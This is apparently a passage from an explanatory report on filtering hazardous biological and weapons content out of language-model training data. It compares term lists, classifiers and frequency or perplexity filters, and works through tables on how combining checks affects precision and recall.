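Most of the text these filters removed was not rare. O'Brien and colleagues' term list flagged about 34.5 million of the 410 million documents in the main stage. Rathi and Radford's document classifier labelled 18% of documents as medical, though only about half of the tokens in those documents were medical. About 77% of all documents contained at least one medical token. A rule that flags the rarest 1% of documents could have removed only a small part of this text.

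Perplexity would probably have been a poor guide too. Biomedical papers are fluent and follow a standard format, and Ankner and colleagues removed most of them when they kept only the high-perplexity half of the Pile. A conventional perplexity filter, which keeps low-perplexity text, would keep them.

A rarity filter might work better on the documents Anthropic wanted to remove, since instructions for making weapons are presumably a small share of the web. But it would also flag thousands of harmless specialist subjects. None of the three papers tested a general rarity filter, so these are inferences from what the content filters removed.

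Frequency was still useful in building the term list. O'Brien and colleagues asked a language model to read 15,231 papers of the kind they wanted to remove and extract scientific terms unlikely to appear in general text. They kept a term only if at least 40% of its occurrences across these papers and general biology papers were in the first group. This method was closer to the log-odds ratio than to a search for rare words, because the counts helped to find words that distinguished papers experts had already judged risky.

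Chen and colleagues tried another measure of this kind, comparing a document's perplexity under an ordinary model with its perplexity under a model specialised in weapons documents. They flagged the document if the specialised model assigned it a much higher probability. Unlike an ordinary perplexity filter, which flags text that differs from a good reference set, this measure flags text that resembles a harmful one.

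### Deleting, ordering or combining

A developer can use a frequency score to delete items, to decide which items to review first, or as one input to a combined score. Deletion relies most on the score, because nobody checks for its mistakes. It is reasonable when losing harmless items does little damage, or when the harm comes from repetition itself, as with private text that a model might memorise.

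Ordering documents for review makes better use of a weak score. Suppose reviewers can read 5,000 of our 10 million documents. A random 5,000 would have about a one in eight chance of containing a harmful document. If reviewers chose 5,000 at random from the rarest 10,000, they would find about 62 harmful documents, because 125 of those 10,000 are harmful in our example. But they would miss fluent harmful text with ordinary frequencies, so they should spend some of their time on random documents.

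A combined score can rank such text highly. In our example, 80% of harmful documents and about 1% of harmless ones are rare enough for the filter to flag, so being rare multiplies the odds that a document is harmful by 80. Not being rare multiplies them by about 0.2. Suppose a content check also gives each document a factor, and the two signals are independent:

| Document | Factor from frequency | Factor from content | Combined factor | Probability of harm |
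|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare wording, mildly suspicious content | 80 | 10 | 800 | 2% |
| Ordinary wording, very suspicious content | 0.2 | 10,000 | 2,000 | 5% |

The combined score ranks the second document higher. A system that sends only rare documents to the content check would never examine it. But the combined score requires running the content check on all 10 million documents, which can take too much computing power if the check is a large model. Multiplying the factors also counts the same evidence twice if the signals overlap. A developer with labelled examples can reduce this double counting by fitting the factors' weights to those examples, for instance with logistic regression.

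### What a second check adds

When a content check is impractical to run on everything, the developer can run it only on what the frequency filter flags, much as the stateful monitor sends only suspicious requests to its second model. Suppose the content check flags 90% of harmful documents and 1% of harmless ones. In our flagged set, it would flag 180 of the 200 harmful documents and 998 of the 99,800 harmless ones. Precision would rise from 0.2% to about 15%, and overall recall would fall from 80% to 72%.

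The benefit of a further check depends on whether its mistakes overlap with those of the first. The table compares three cases, all with the same 90% and 1% rates across the 100,000 documents that the frequency filter flagged. A document stays flagged only if it fails every check.

| Content checks | Harmful documents still flagged | Harmless documents still flagged | Precision | Overall recall |
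|---|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 180 | 998 | 15% | 72% |
| Two independent checks | 162 | 10 | 94% | 65% |
| Two correlated checks | 171 | 499 | 26% | 68% |
| The same check twice | 180 | 998 | 15% | 72% |

The two checks are independent here if, among harmless documents and among harmful ones, a mistake by the first doesn't make a mistake by the second more likely. An independent second check clears 99% of the first one's false positives. A correlated one clears only half of them, perhaps because both checks react to any mention of a virus. Among documents that the first check has flagged, the correlated check flags 95% of the harmful ones and 50% of the harmless ones, so it multiplies the odds of harm by only 1.9, compared with 90 for an independent check.

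The frequency filter can overlap with the content check in the same way. A classifier that wrongly flags 1% of ordinary documents might do worse on strange ones, because its training data contained few of them. If it wrongly flags 5% of the harmless documents that the frequency filter passes to it, 4,990 harmless documents remain flagged and precision is 3.5% instead of 15%. The developer should measure the content check's error rate on documents that the frequency filter has flagged.

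The filter in *Deep Ignorance* combined a term list with a classifier, which helped but probably shared some of the term list's errors. The classifier almost halved the share of documents removed in the final stage, with no clear loss of protection. However, O'Brien and colleagues built the term list and much of the classifier's training data from the same set of papers, and both checks wrongly flagged the articles about oil prices and basketball.

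In Anthropic's experiments, requiring two checks to flag a document before removing it gave slightly worse results than using one check. The researchers also tried removing any document flagged by either their classifier or a list of dangerous names. This can raise recall, because one check may catch what the other misses, but they found no consistent improvement. They suggest that the classifier already caught most documents containing those names.

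A second check is more likely to help if it uses information that the first one lacked. Anthropic describes an example from its work on nuclear safeguards, where a classifier flagged some real conversations. A later step reviewed several of these together and, with the added context, correctly identified some of them as harmless discussions of current events.
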